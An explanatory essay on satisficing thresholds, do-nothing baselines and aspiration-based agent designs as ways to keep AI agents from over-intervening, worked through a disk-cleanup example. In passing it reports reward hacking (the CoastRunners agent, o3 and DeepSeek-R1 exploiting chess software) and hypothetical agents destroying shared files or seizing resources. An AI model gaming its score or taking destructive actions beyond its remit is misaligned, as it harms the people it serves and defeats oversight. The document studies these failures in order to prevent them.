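# Satisficing rules and the do-nothing baseline as decision criteria for AI agents

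## Maximising, good enough and doing nothing: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a program that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, such as running commands on a server or booking travel. In the textbook account, the agent is a maximiser, which means it always picks the option with the highest expected score on some numerical measure. Satisficing rules and do-nothing baselines amend that account to address the worry that a capable agent with a slightly wrong score will do far more than anyone asked. A satisficing rule sets a threshold and lets the agent accept any option that reaches it. A do-nothing baseline describes how the world would be if the agent had not acted, and rules built on it keep the results of the agent's actions close to that state.

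### States, actions and expected score

Say an agent looks after a server, and tonight's backup will fail unless the disk has enough free space. The state is everything that affects what happens next, including how full the disk is, which files are on it and when the backup starts. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as deleting a folder. One action is to do nothing, which researchers call the no-op and write as ∅. After each action, the world moves to a new state and the agent receives a number called the reward. The probability of each new state depends on the old state and the action, but not on how the old state came about.

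A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts over time, consists of states, actions, probabilities and rewards. "Markov" means that once the present state is known, knowing the past does not improve predictions of what happens next.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state or, if the policy is randomised, a probability to each action in each state. A run's score is the total reward the agent collects while following the policy. Because the world is partly random, the same policy can produce different scores on different runs. A maximiser therefore compares policies by their expected score, which is the average score over all possible runs, weighted by each run's probability.

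For a single choice, a maximiser takes the action with the highest expected value. Let P(s) be the probability that an action leads to outcome s, and V(s) the value of that outcome. The action's expected value is the sum of P(s) × V(s) over all its possible outcomes. The economist Herbert Simon stated this rule in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) as one of the classical rules he was about to criticise. If value is measured in gigabytes freed, a deletion that frees 40 GB half the time and otherwise fails has an expected value of 20 GB, so a maximiser prefers it to a certain 19 GB.

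No trained system is exactly a maximiser. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that a model may be unable to represent the best policy, that its training data are only a sample of the world it will meet, and that training stops before it reaches the best solution it could have found. The maximiser is still the right case to study first, because training pushes systems towards maximising.

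### A score that is only a proxy

A different gap arises before training starts. The people who run the server want a working backup and intact files, but the agent needs a goal that a program can measure, such as gigabytes freed. That number is a proxy score, a measure that only approximates what people want. Maier and colleagues argue that some gap of this kind is unavoidable, because a learning algorithm requires an explicit function, while human preferences are vague, vary with context and leave many edge cases unstated. Learning the score from human feedback, as developers of language models do, does not remove the gap, because the learned score has errors of its own.

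People choose a proxy because it usually rises along with the real goal. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In the standard AI example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race. Similarly, when the language models OpenAI o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to beat a chess engine, they often exploited flaws in the software around the game after assessing the opponent as too strong to beat by legal play.

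Optimising harder for a decent proxy can make it harmful. If M is the proxy and G is the true goal, the error between them is ξ = M − G. Stronger optimisation amounts to keeping only the candidates in the top fraction α by proxy score and making α smaller. A candidate can reach the top because G is large or because ξ is large, and which of the two dominates depends on their tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. If G has the heavier tail, further selection still finds good candidates, and the regime is benign. As the tail of the error grows heavier, the link between proxy and goal weakens until further selection achieves nothing (weak Goodhart). If the error's tail is heavier still, the expected value of G falls as the proxy rises, in the worst cases without any lower bound (strong Goodhart).

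El-Mhamdi and Hoang, and later Majka and El-Mhamdi, proved these results for particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues go further and call the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves free. I think this claim is weaker than the rest of the argument, which does not depend on it. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure the tail of the error. This is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of disaster as much as confident forecasts of safety, and it means nobody can say in advance how much optimisation is too much.

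Their remedy is to limit training, by stopping it early or restricting what the model can represent. Satisficing rules and baselines instead build the limit into the rule the trained agent uses to choose.

### Simon's "good enough" and its second career

The idea of settling for enough is much older than the worry about AI. Simon set it out in *Administrative Behavior* in 1947, developed it in the 1955 paper and introduced the word "satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in 1956. He was addressing nearly the opposite problem to the one AI raises. Economists pictured a decision-maker who attaches a value and a probability to every possible outcome and then computes the best choice, but Simon saw no evidence that people facing complex choices do this, or could.

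Simon replaced the calculation with an aspiration level, the point at which an outcome counts as satisfactory. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. A rational seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers arrive one at a time, and he may have to answer each before he sees the next. If he knew the probabilities of all future offers, he could work out the best acceptance price for each day, which equals what he can expect to get by holding out. Since he doesn't know them, he starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, until somebody meets it. More generally, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are not.

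Satisficing can require far less search than maximising. Simon tried a similar procedure on two middle-game chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one. There were about 10²⁴ legal variations over the next sixteen moves, eight for each player, but he needed to examine fewer than a hundred.

Simon's 1955 rule has the chooser look for an option whose possible outcomes are *all* satisfactory, a detail that later accounts tend to omit. In the AI literature, a satisficer usually checks only whether the expected score reaches the threshold, so a gamble with a good average and a ruinous worst case can pass that check but fail Simon's.

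The reason for satisficing was always a shortage of computing power and information. Simon wrote that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). Two decades later, in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) said that management scientists could either simplify a problem until its optimum became computable, or keep more of the real world in the model and accept a good enough decision that took a reasonable amount of computation. Computer scientists still use the idea in this sense. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, applies it to agents built on language models, which cannot work out the best course over all possible futures and so generate one that looks adequate given their information, time and computing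 budget.

Writers on AI safety adopted the word "satisficing" for a different purpose. They wanted a rule under which an agent capable of maximising would not do so. The posts collected under *Mild optimization*, a topic page on the AI safety discussion forum LessWrong, give a rough chronology. Stuart Armstrong raised an objection in 2011 in "Satisficers want to become maximisers". Jessica Taylor wrote there in 2015 about quantilizers, which pick at random from the better part of ordinary behaviour. In 2023 Jobst Heitzig announced SatisfIA, a project on AI that "satisfies without overdoing it".

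The change of purpose matters, even though both uses share the word "satisficing". Simon's seller is restrained largely by his circumstances, because he takes the first good offer and first offers tend to be ordinary. An agent that can survey every option at once has no first offer, and a threshold alone does not determine which acceptable option to take.

### Doing too much and doing too little

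Both families of rules should prevent over-intervention, which comes in two forms. An agent may act when nothing was needed, as when it deletes files even though the disk already has room for the backup. Or it may do more than was needed, as when the disk is short by a few gigabytes and the agent clears all of it. The opposite failure is harmful passivity, in which an agent does too little or nothing about a problem it could have fixed, as when it leaves a full disk alone and the backup fails. Any rule that restrains an agent risks reducing over-intervention at the expense of more harmful passivity, so a fair test has to count both.

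Designers might restrain how hard an agent optimises, meaning how far it searches for ever higher scores, or how far its effects depart from a baseline. The baseline is the state or course of events used for comparison. Restraining one does not necessarily restrain the other, since an agent may search very hard for a plan that changes almost nothing or, after barely searching, stumble on one that changes a great deal.

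Eliezer Yudkowsky's pink car example shows why one would want both limits. Suppose somebody asks a very powerful AI to paint one car pink. *Mild optimization*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes the desired behaviour, in which the AI paints the car and stops. Mild optimisation means any design in which an agent pursues its goal this way, without searching for extreme ways to raise the score.

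Giving a maximiser a small goal does not limit how much it will do to achieve it. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car earns nothing. The AI can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it will choose a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success over one with a 0.999 chance. It will turn all the matter within reach into pink cars if that plan makes it slightly more probable than any other that at least one car is pink.

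If a maximising AI is also told to keep side effects low, it will push its measured impact towards zero with the same intensity, out to the twentieth decimal place, and search through strange plans to do it. If the impact measure has even a subtle flaw, that search is likely to find it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, with the impact measure as the proxy. Mildness without a limit on side effects fails in a different way, because a plan that takes little effort to find may still fill galaxies with pink cars.

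Arbital treats satisficing and low impact as complements, so an agent would get its impact fairly low, regard that as good enough, and stop. The reasoning comes from computer security, where designers try to make each part safe by itself and then design the rest as if that part had a flaw. Arbital supports this with a thought experiment, without a theorem or a measurement, and leaves open how to build either limit.

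### The disk-space example

The rules can be compared using a small invented example. Tonight's backup needs 20 GB of free disk space, the disk is full, and the agent has five options. Each option's outcome is certain, so its expected score is the number of gigabytes it frees.

| Option | GB freed (proxy score) | Departure from baseline, d | Harm the score ignores | Share of careful operators who would choose it | True worth |
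|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing (∅) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A: clear temporary files | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B: compress old logs | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 10 |
| C: delete old logs | 30 | 8 | 5 | 0.09 | 5 |
| D: wipe the shared archive | 400 | 60 | 100 | 0.01 | −90 |

The departure d measures how much the option changes compared with leaving the server alone. The harm is the damage to things that people care about but the score leaves out, such as the colleagues' files in the shared archive. True worth is 10 if the backup runs, minus the harm. Option A frees too little space, so the backup fails and the option is worth no more than doing nothing. Option B is the best choice, with a true worth of 10. Option C also saves the backup but destroys logs that somebody may want, so its true worth is 10 − 5 = 5. Option D's true worth is 10 − 100 = −90.

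The column for careful operators shows what sensible people habitually do when a disk is full. One in a hundred of them would wipe the archive, and seven in ten would leave this backup without enough space, so copying ordinary caution doesn't guarantee that the job gets done.

A maximiser looks only at the gigabytes column, compares 0, 12, 22, 30 and 400, and picks D. The result is 90 points worse than doing nothing and 100 points worse than compressing the logs. As the proxy score rises, true worth never falls up to option B, but it falls with every increase after that. The agent is right that wiping the archive frees 400 GB, and an agent with better forecasts would make the same choice with more confidence.

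Suppose instead that the disk already had 20 GB free, so that the backup would run whatever the agent did. Doing nothing would then be worth 10, and wiping the archive would still be worth −90. The maximiser would wipe it anyway, because its score is based on gigabytes freed, whether or not anyone needs them.

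## Satisficing thresholds and what they leave undecided

Writers on decision-making use "satisficing" for at least four rules. All four involve a threshold, but they differ in how the agent uses it to choose an action. In the table, U(a) is the expected score of action a, and τ (tau) is the threshold, here the 20 GB that the backup needs.

| Rule | What the agent does | Choice on the full disk | True worth |
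|---|---|---|---|
| Plain threshold | Takes any action with U(a) ≥ τ | B, C or D | −25 on average, if it picks uniformly |
| First acceptable option | Examines actions in some order and stops at the first with U(a) ≥ τ | B, C or D, depending on the order | 10, 5 or −90 |
| Pass-or-fail score | Counts reaching τ as 1 and missing it as 0, then maximises the expected value | D, once outcomes are uncertain | about −90 |
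| Near-best | Takes any action that scores at least (1 − ε) times the highest U | D, with ε = 0.05 | −90 |

### Four rules on one full disk

The plain threshold only sorts the options into acceptable and unacceptable. Compressing the logs (22 GB), deleting them (30 GB) and wiping the archive (400 GB) all pass. If the agent picks among them with equal probability, the expected true worth is (10 + 5 − 90) / 3 = −25. That is better than the maximiser's −90 but worse than leaving the server alone, which is worth 0.

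Raising the threshold τ makes the result worse. At τ = 0, all five options pass, and picking one uniformly at random is worth −15 on average. The average falls to −18.75 at τ = 12 and −42.5 at τ = 30. Above 30, only the wipe passes, and it is worth −90. The option a maximiser would choose has the highest score, so it passes every threshold that any option passes, and raising τ removes the more modest options first.

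Stopping at the first acceptable option comes closest to what Simon's house seller does. If the agent considers the options in order of their popularity among careful operators, it rejects both clearing temporary files and doing nothing, then stops at log compression, which has a true worth of 10. If it starts with the largest folder instead, as a disk-cleaning tool might, it wipes the archive. In a random order, each of the three acceptable options is equally likely to come up before the other two, so the expected worth is again −25.

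What the threshold measures also matters. Say the disk already has 20 GB free and the agent considers doing nothing first. If the threshold applies to free space, doing nothing passes and the agent stops. If it applies to gigabytes freed, doing nothing scores 0 and fails, so the agent clears space that nobody needs.

Under the pass-or-fail rule, the expected value of an action is the probability that it reaches the threshold. When outcomes are certain, B, C and D tie at 1, and the rule works like the plain threshold, but uncertainty breaks the tie. Suppose the size of the backup varies from night to night, and the chance that the space suffices is 0.95 for compressing the logs, 0.99 for deleting them and 0.9999 for wiping the archive. The agent then wipes the archive. This raises the chance of a successful backup by 0.0499 compared with compression, a gain of about half a point when a backup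 is worth 10, but it also does 100 points of harm.

The near-best rule with ε = 0.05 requires a score of at least 0.95 × 400 = 380, and only the wipe reaches that. Log compression would not pass until ε rose to 0.945. The rule is a sensible way to save computation, but it does not restrain the agent, because the most extreme option sets the threshold. If somebody attached a 4,000 GB archive that the agent could wipe, the threshold would rise to 3,800 GB, although the backup would still need only 20 GB.

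### Why a threshold alone does not make an agent mild

The AI that turns everything into pink cars in Yudkowsky's example follows the pass-or-fail rule. According to Arbital, an agent of this kind will use up all the energy there is if, for every plan it could adopt, there is another that it prefers and that takes one more erg, a tiny amount of energy. This condition holds if extra resources always add a little to the probability of success. They usually would, since the agent could guard the car, check the paint, check the instruments that checked the paint, and paint spares. Nick Bostrom also warns in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an agent with a limited goal may keep pursuing more certainty in this way.

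An obvious repair is to put a threshold on the probability of passing as well. In Arbital's version, the agent may adopt any plan with an expected value of at least 0.95 on the pass-or-fail score. Compressing the logs now qualifies, but so does wiping the archive, at 0.9999. The repaired rule is a plain threshold again, so it permits mild plans but doesn't rule out extreme ones.

A threshold on the finished plan can also leave open how the agent chooses among candidates while planning. The agent ranks candidates at many points, and at each one a programmer could as easily have it take the top candidate as a random good one. The agent may therefore still maximise in the steps that produce the plan. Armstrong's argument that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser is the most extreme case.

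A defender of satisficing could accept all of this and reply that no real agent draws uniformly from the set of all acceptable plans. Agents consider plans in some order, and a sensible order may restrain them enough. In the example, any order that puts log compression ahead of deletion and wiping gives the best result. A tie-break, such as choosing the acceptable option with the least impact, can have the same effect. An agent built on a language model may even get a reasonable order without extra design, because the first plan it generates tends to be one that people commonly use.

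The reply is correct, but it means that the agent's safety comes from the search order, not the threshold. Further training on the score may change that order, because it rewards high-scoring plans and so tends to move them to the front. A good order also fails when the threshold is too high for every moderate option. If the backup needed 35 GB, even the most cautious search would pass over compression and deletion and reach the wipe, unless the agent could also give up.

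### The philosophical dispute over settling for less

Moral philosophers use satisficing differently. Consequentialists judge an act by its consequences, and under classical consequentialism a person must always do whatever has the best consequences. Critics object that this is too demanding, since it might oblige anyone with money to spare to give most of it away. Michael Slote proposed a weaker requirement, under which an act is permissible if its consequences are good enough.

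Philip Pettit objected that a person who can see a better option, at no extra cost, has no reason to take a worse one. The objection does not apply to Simon's seller, but it does apply to an agent that can see all its options. However, an AI agent using an imperfect proxy score may have a reason that a person judging by true value lacks, because an extraordinarily high score can be a sign that something has gone wrong. The 22 GB option may therefore be the better one despite its lower score.

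Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, raised a more damaging objection. He argued that each of the several versions of the view he formulated permits a person to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one.

A small change to the disk example tests this. In this version, a scheduled script is about to compress the old logs. If the agent does nothing, the backup runs without harm, which is worth 10. If the agent cancels the script and deletes the logs, the outcome is worth 5. The threshold is 5 and applies to true worth, so a flawed proxy can't explain the result. Both options meet the threshold, so the rule allows the agent to interfere and make things worse.

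Bradley's objection therefore succeeds against the plain threshold. It shows that the rule permits over-intervention, and that a perfect score would not fix this.

How much this matters depends on what the rule is for. A moral theory that only sorts acts into permissible and impermissible gives no further guidance for choosing among the permissible ones, so a bad act on the permissible side counts directly against the theory. A designer has to add some way of choosing among the acceptable options anyway, and could have the agent do nothing whenever doing nothing meets the threshold. This solves the case of the cancelled script but not that of the original full disk, where doing nothing falls short and the agent may still delete logs that it could have compressed.

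Richard Yetter Chappell tried to repair satisficing consequentialism by placing the limit on effort instead of outcomes. On his version, a situation can require only so much willpower of people, and they must do at least as much good as they could with the effort they make. Cancelling the script takes effort and does less good than sitting still, so his version forbids it. Slater rejects this repair in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*. *When Enough Is Not Enough* proposes another limit, a sufficiently high ratio of the good an act does to the burden it places on the person.

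Neither idea transfers well to an agent with a proxy score, such as gigabytes of disk space freed. Compressing the logs and wiping the archive may each take a single command, but wiping the archive frees more space. An agent that frees as much space as it can for that effort will wipe the archive, and so will one that maximizes the space freed per unit of burden. Chappell's repair works in ethics because it is applied to the good itself rather than to a proxy.

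In any version of the moral theory, a strict standard also hardly lightens anyone's obligations, while a loose one permits acts that seem plainly wrong. The plain threshold in the disk example has a similar problem, because a strict τ permits only the wipe and a loose one permits every action.

### Satisficing in bandit learning

Computer scientists have studied satisficing most precisely in the bandit problem, a simple model of learning by trial and error. An agent chooses repeatedly among K actions, or "arms", named after the levers of slot machines. Arm i pays 1 with a fixed probability pᵢ, which the agent doesn't know, and otherwise pays 0. Researchers measure performance by regret, the expected reward that the agent loses by not choosing the best arm every time. If p* is the best arm's probability and E[nᵢ] is the expected number of times the agent chooses arm i, then

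regret = Σ (p* − pᵢ) × E[nᵢ].

If an agent has no prior knowledge of the arms, its regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of trials, so it has no upper limit.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, described two satisficing methods for this problem. In policy satisficing, the agent checks whether any arm's average reward so far exceeds the aspiration level R. If so, it chooses the arm with the highest average, and if not, it chooses at random. In risk-sensitive satisficing, the agent always chooses the arm with the highest value of

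nᵢ × (Eᵢ − R),

where nᵢ is the number of times it has tried the arm and Eᵢ is the arm's average reward.

Multiplying by nᵢ makes the agent take chances on unfamiliar arms when every arm averages below R, and favour familiar arms among those that average above it. Say one arm has averaged 0.4 over seven trials and another 0.6 over two. If R is 0.7, both fall short, with values of −2.1 and −0.2, and the agent picks the second arm, which it has tried less. If R is 0.3, both pass, with values of 0.7 and 0.6, and the agent picks the first arm even though its average is lower.

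Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that if at least one arm has an expected reward pᵢ above R, the agent will, after enough trials, choose only such arms. Each time the agent chooses an arm, that arm's value changes by pᵢ − R on average. The value of an inadequate arm therefore falls as the agent keeps choosing it, until it drops below the value of an adequate arm the agent has not been choosing. An adequate arm's value rises with use, so once the agent has settled on one, it keeps choosing it.

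They also showed that regret stays below a fixed limit if R lies midway between the probabilities of the best and second-best arms. The best arm's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of trials n, while random fluctuations grow only with √n. The chance of a wrong choice therefore falls exponentially, so the expected total number of wrong choices is finite. For two arms with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, their formula gives a limit of about 4.9 lost rewards, however long the agent runs. They acknowledge that approximations in the proof could make the limit inaccurate, but their simulations supported it.

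The result doesn't contradict the logarithmic minimum, which assumes an agent without prior knowledge. An agent that knows a level between the values of the two best arms already has considerable information. Only the best arm is acceptable at that level, so satisficing and maximising are the same there.

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) tests risk-sensitive satisficing with reachable and unreachable levels, using 1,000 simulations of eight arms whose probabilities were drawn at random between 0 and 1. The main competitor was SAT-UCB+, a satisficing method that rates rarely tried arms optimistically until one of them meets the level. With the level midway between the two best arms, risk-sensitive satisficing had lower regret than SAT-UCB+. With the level at 1.0, which effectively no arm could reach, risk-sensitive satisficing never stopped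 exploring, and its regret grew linearly.

A version that lowers the level as it learns did better than SAT-UCB+, even when the level started at 1.0. As evidence against the other arms builds up, the level falls towards the observed average of the best-looking arm, much as Simon's seller cuts his price when no offer meets it. The finite-regret proof doesn't cover a changing level. As a baseline, Shinriki and colleagues also included Thompson sampling, a standard optimising method that draws a plausible probability for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw. They wrote that showing that any method was superior was not their main aim.

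They also found that the agent's estimate of an abandoned arm drifts back towards the aspiration level, even though the agent keeps all its data. In one simulation, the aspiration level was 0.6 and the worse arm gave a reward 20% of the time. After the agent stopped choosing that arm, its estimate of the arm rose back to 0.6. The drift could help an animal whose old feeding ground may have recovered, but it would be awkward in an agent that had abandoned an option because the option did damage.

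This work was designed to reduce search, not to restrain an agent. Regret would be the wrong measure of restraint because it treats every shortfall from the highest score as a loss. In the full-disk example, wiping the archive has a regret of zero, while compressing the logs has a regret of 378 GB. S-regret counts only shortfalls below the threshold, but compression, deletion and wiping all have an S-regret of zero.

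An unreachable threshold is more dangerous on a server than in a bandit problem. If the backup needed 500 GB, no option would meet the threshold. An agent using policy satisficing would then choose at random, and one using risk-sensitive satisficing would choose the option it had tried least. Either agent should stop and ask somebody, but would eventually wipe the archive instead.

### Several thresholds at once

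A minimum score can never exclude the highest-scoring option, but a limit on some other quantity can. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) defines satisficing as meeting several thresholds at once without pursuing any one objective to the extreme. The thresholds are non-substitutable, so a surplus on one cannot make up for a failure on another.

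O'Neill and colleagues use the Doughnut as their model, a ring-shaped diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner edge marks the minimum people need of things such as health and education, and its outer edge marks environmental limits such as those on climate change and water use. Acceptable outcomes lie between the two. They would use the diagram to guide AI development, together with measures such as caps on data centres' energy use.

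For the server, the thresholds might be freeing at least 20 GB and losing no logs or shared files. Doing nothing and clearing temporary files fail the first threshold, deleting the logs and wiping the archive fail the second, and only compression meets both. The thresholds need to be separate because if the agent subtracted the harm from the gigabytes freed, wiping the archive would score 400 − 100 = 300 and beat compression, which would score 22.

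The proposal is an argument about economic policy and includes no algorithm or experiment. O'Neill and colleagues write that a paperclip-maximiser disaster is harder to imagine from an AI tasked with bringing everyone within the Doughnut than from one that maximises GDP. That may be true, but the difficulty of imagining a disaster is weak evidence about what a capable agent would do.

Setting several thresholds still protects only what somebody thought to list. An agent that has to spare the logs and the archive might still delete another server's backups. Thresholds can also conflict. If the backup needed 25 GB and the logs had to survive, none of the five options would pass. And an agent that maximises the probability of meeting every threshold is again trying to become as certain as possible, now about several things at once. O'Neill and colleagues say that satisficing means more than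 finding any outcome within the limits, but they give no rule for choosing among the outcomes that qualify.

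## Aiming for a target value instead of a minimum

Unlike a threshold, a target can exclude the highest-scoring option, because an agent that overshoots has missed it. SatisfIA, Heitzig's project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents around this idea. Its researchers would ask a climate-managing AI to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, rather than to maximise some function of warming and GDP. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects the project's working ideas in a series of posts. In the simplest design, the agent tries to make its expected total equal a given target value, which the project calls an aspiration.

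A higher score is still better for a satisficer, whereas an agent that aims for a target value can use a measure that nobody wants to raise without limit, such as room temperature or a client's body weight.

### How the agent keeps the target within reach

The agent plans using a Markov decision process that models its task. The process has finitely many states and never visits the same one twice. Each step changes the measured quantity by an amount δ, and the total is the sum of these changes.

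Before it acts, the agent works backwards from the end of the task. For each state s it computes Vmin(s) and Vmax(s), the lowest and highest expected totals that any policy could still achieve from there. It does the same for each action a in that state:

Qmax(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [δ(s, a, s′) + Vmax(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Vmax(s) is the largest Qmax(s, a) among the available actions. Qmin and Vmin follow in the same way, with the smallest value in place of the largest. The agent then starts with a target E(s) and proceeds as follows.

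1. It gives every action a target of its own, E(s, a). This equals E(s) if E(s) lies between Qmin(s, a) and Qmax(s, a), and otherwise equals the nearer end of that range.
2. It picks one action a⁻ whose target is at or below E(s) and one action a⁺ whose target is at or above it.
3. It takes a⁺ with probability p = (E(s) − E(s, a⁻)) / (E(s, a⁺) − E(s, a⁻)), and otherwise takes a⁻. If the two targets are equal, any probability works.
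4. It computes how far up the chosen action's range the target lies, λ = (E(s, a) − Qmin(s, a)) / (Qmax(s, a) − Qmin(s, a)). In the next state, it places its new target equally far up the range: E(s′) = Vmin(s′) + λ × (Vmax(s′) − Vmin(s′)).
5. It repeats the procedure from s′ until the task ends.

One of the project's examples is a household robot that should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take a bus that gets there in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Staying at home yields no apples, walking yields between 3 and 6, and taking the bus yields between 2 and 4 on average.

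If the robot considers staying and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys three apples. If it considers the bus, the target lies within the bus's range, so it takes the bus for certain. The target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so on arrival the robot aims for 3.75 apples, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. The higher target makes up for the days when the bus is late, because 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

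### The guarantee and its limits

If the model predicts correctly and the initial target lies between Vmin and Vmax for the starting state, the agent meets the target in expectation. No policy can meet a target outside that range.

The proof works backwards from the end of the task, where nothing remains to be gained, so the only feasible target is 0 and the agent meets it. Now suppose the agent meets its target from every state that could come next. Because it uses the same λ for all of them, the expected total after an action lies a fraction λ of the way from Qmin to Qmax, which is that action's target. The probability p makes the two actions' targets average to E(s), so the agent also meets its target one step earlier. Repeating this argument shows that it meets its target from the start. The argument always applies because Steps 1 and 4 keep every target within the achievable range.

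A much cruder agent could provide the same guarantee by tossing a weighted coin at the start, then either maximising or minimising throughout. If asked to restore the pre-industrial temperature, it might cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that give the right average temperature. The project's researchers raise this case themselves and call the method catastrophic for safety.

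The algorithm avoids some but not all of these extremes. Once the agent takes an action whose range excludes the current target, it has to behave exactly like a maximiser or a minimiser for the rest of the task.

### Twenty gigabytes on average

On the full disk, a target of 20 GB is feasible because the options free between 0 and 400 GB. No single option frees exactly 20 GB, so the agent has to mix options. Doing nothing (∅) and clearing temporary files (A) free less than the target, while compressing logs (B), deleting logs (C) and wiping the archive (D) free more. Pairing one option below the target with one above it gives six possible pairs. The standard deviation measures how widely the gigabytes freed vary around their average.

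| Mix that averages 20 GB | Probability of the larger option | Standard deviation, GB | Expected departure d | Expected true worth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ∅ and B | 0.909 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 9.1 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| ∅ and C | 0.667 | 14.1 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| A and C | 0.444 | 8.9 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| A and D | 0.021 | 55.1 | 2.2 | −1.9 |
| ∅ and D | 0.05 | 87.2 | 3.0 | −4.5 |

Mixing A and B at 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 22 = 20 GB and a true worth of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Mixing doing nothing and D at 0.95 and 0.05 gives 0.05 × 400 = 20 GB and a true worth of 0.05 × (−90) = −4.5. The guarantee does not distinguish between these mixtures because both give 20 GB.

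The target does, however, limit how often the agent wipes the archive. No option frees a negative amount, so a policy that averages 20 GB can free 400 GB at most one time in twenty. An agent that picked one of the six pairs at random would average 2.7 points, compared with −25 for the plain threshold with a uniform choice. But the target doesn't limit the damage a wipe does. If the wipe did 1,000 points of harm instead of 100, the average over the six pairs would fall to −7.9. Even at a 5% chance per night, the agent would more likely than not wipe the archive within two weeks.

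An expected total is also the wrong goal for this task because the backup needs 20 GB every night, and the mix of A and B leaves it short one night in five. A household that shops every week, by contrast, can tolerate too few apples one week and too many the next.

Replacing the single target with an interval helps. If any average from 20 to 25 GB is acceptable, the agent can compress the logs, which is worth 10. The project proved the same guarantee for intervals and prefers them because hitting an exact value requires an unusually precise policy, which may be dangerous. However, the mix of doing nothing and wiping the archive also meets the interval.

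### Several measures at once

One way to exclude that mix is to set a target for the archive as well as for disk space. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024, corrected 2025) extends the algorithm to any number d of measures. The agent aims at a target set, a region that contains every acceptable combination of expected totals, instead of a number or an interval. If someone wants ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, at no more than one euro each, the set contains all combinations in which the fruit adds up to ten and the cost is at most ten euros.

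The region must be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. It can also include limits on probabilities. For example, the server's owners could accept any policy that frees 20 to 25 GB on average and has at most a 0.001 chance of destroying shared files. Both mixes in the table that include D would then fail, while compression would pass.

Tracking every achievable combination would take a lot of computation, because the region they form can have very many corners. Dima and colleagues replace this region with a simplex, which has d + 1 corners for d measures (a triangle for two, a tetrahedron for three). Each corner is the expected total of one reference policy. They prove that if a target set is feasible, some choice of reference policies gives a simplex that overlaps it.

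At each step, the agent picks one candidate action freely and one more in the direction of each corner. For each candidate, it shifts a copy of the target set to where that action can reach and shrinks the copy if it does not fit. It then assigns the candidates probabilities so that the average of the copies lies inside the original set, giving the freely chosen action as much probability as possible. Such probabilities always exist, because shifts in different directions can cancel out. After acting, the agent shifts and shrinks the set again to fit the state it has reached.

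Shrinking the set can also help by ruling out maximisation. Suppose the initial goal is "at least 20 GB", which makes the agent a satisficer. As the set shrinks, its upper end may drop below the highest achievable total, so reaching that total no longer counts as success. Dima and colleagues conclude that their agent avoids maximisation in more situations than a satisficer would.

If the target set is a simplex, choosing an action takes time proportional to d⁴ times the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. Preparation takes longer because computing each candidate reference policy requires a pass through every combination of state, action and next state. Dima and colleagues could not prove how many passes the search for suitable policies needs, but they conjecture that the number grows in proportion to d. In 1,000 simulations for each d from 1 to 8, on random ten-step problems,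 the average number of passes stayed below 2d + 1. This is encouraging for scaling with the number of measures, but a real server has far too many possible states for even one complete pass.

### Choosing among policies that meet the target

Extra measures, like extra thresholds, cover only listed harms, so the project's researchers also want generic safety criteria that require no knowledge of human values. A maximiser usually has only one best policy, or a few equivalent ones, while a target leaves many policies to choose from, and the criteria guide that choice. The researchers have proposed or discussed the following criteria.

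| Criterion | What the agent should prefer |
|---|---|
| Variance of the total | Results that stay close to their average |
| Deviation from the current target | Actions whose own targets lie near E(s) |
| Extremity of the target | Actions whose targets lie near the middle of their range |
| Extremity of the step | Small immediate changes in the measured quantity |
| Disordering potential | States from which it could not make the future very unpredictable |
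| Deviation from a default policy | Behaviour like that of people doing similar tasks |
| Distance from the starting state | Ending the task with the world much as it was |
| Power | Holding few resources and little control |

Strictly speaking, variance and deviation from the current target are performance criteria, though they can also steer an agent away from extremes. Dima and colleagues add that an agent with an imperfect model might favour actions it can learn from.

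The most original of these is disordering potential, the greatest Shannon entropy (a standard measure of unpredictability) that the agent could give to the future course of events if it tried. The agent can compute it backwards, like Vmax, using H(s) = log Σ exp H(s, a), where the sum runs over all actions and H(s, a) is the entropy still possible after action a. An agent with administrator rights on every server in a company has a high disordering potential even if it never misuses them. The criterion would steer the agent away from acquiring those rights, because a later malfunction could do more damage if it had them.

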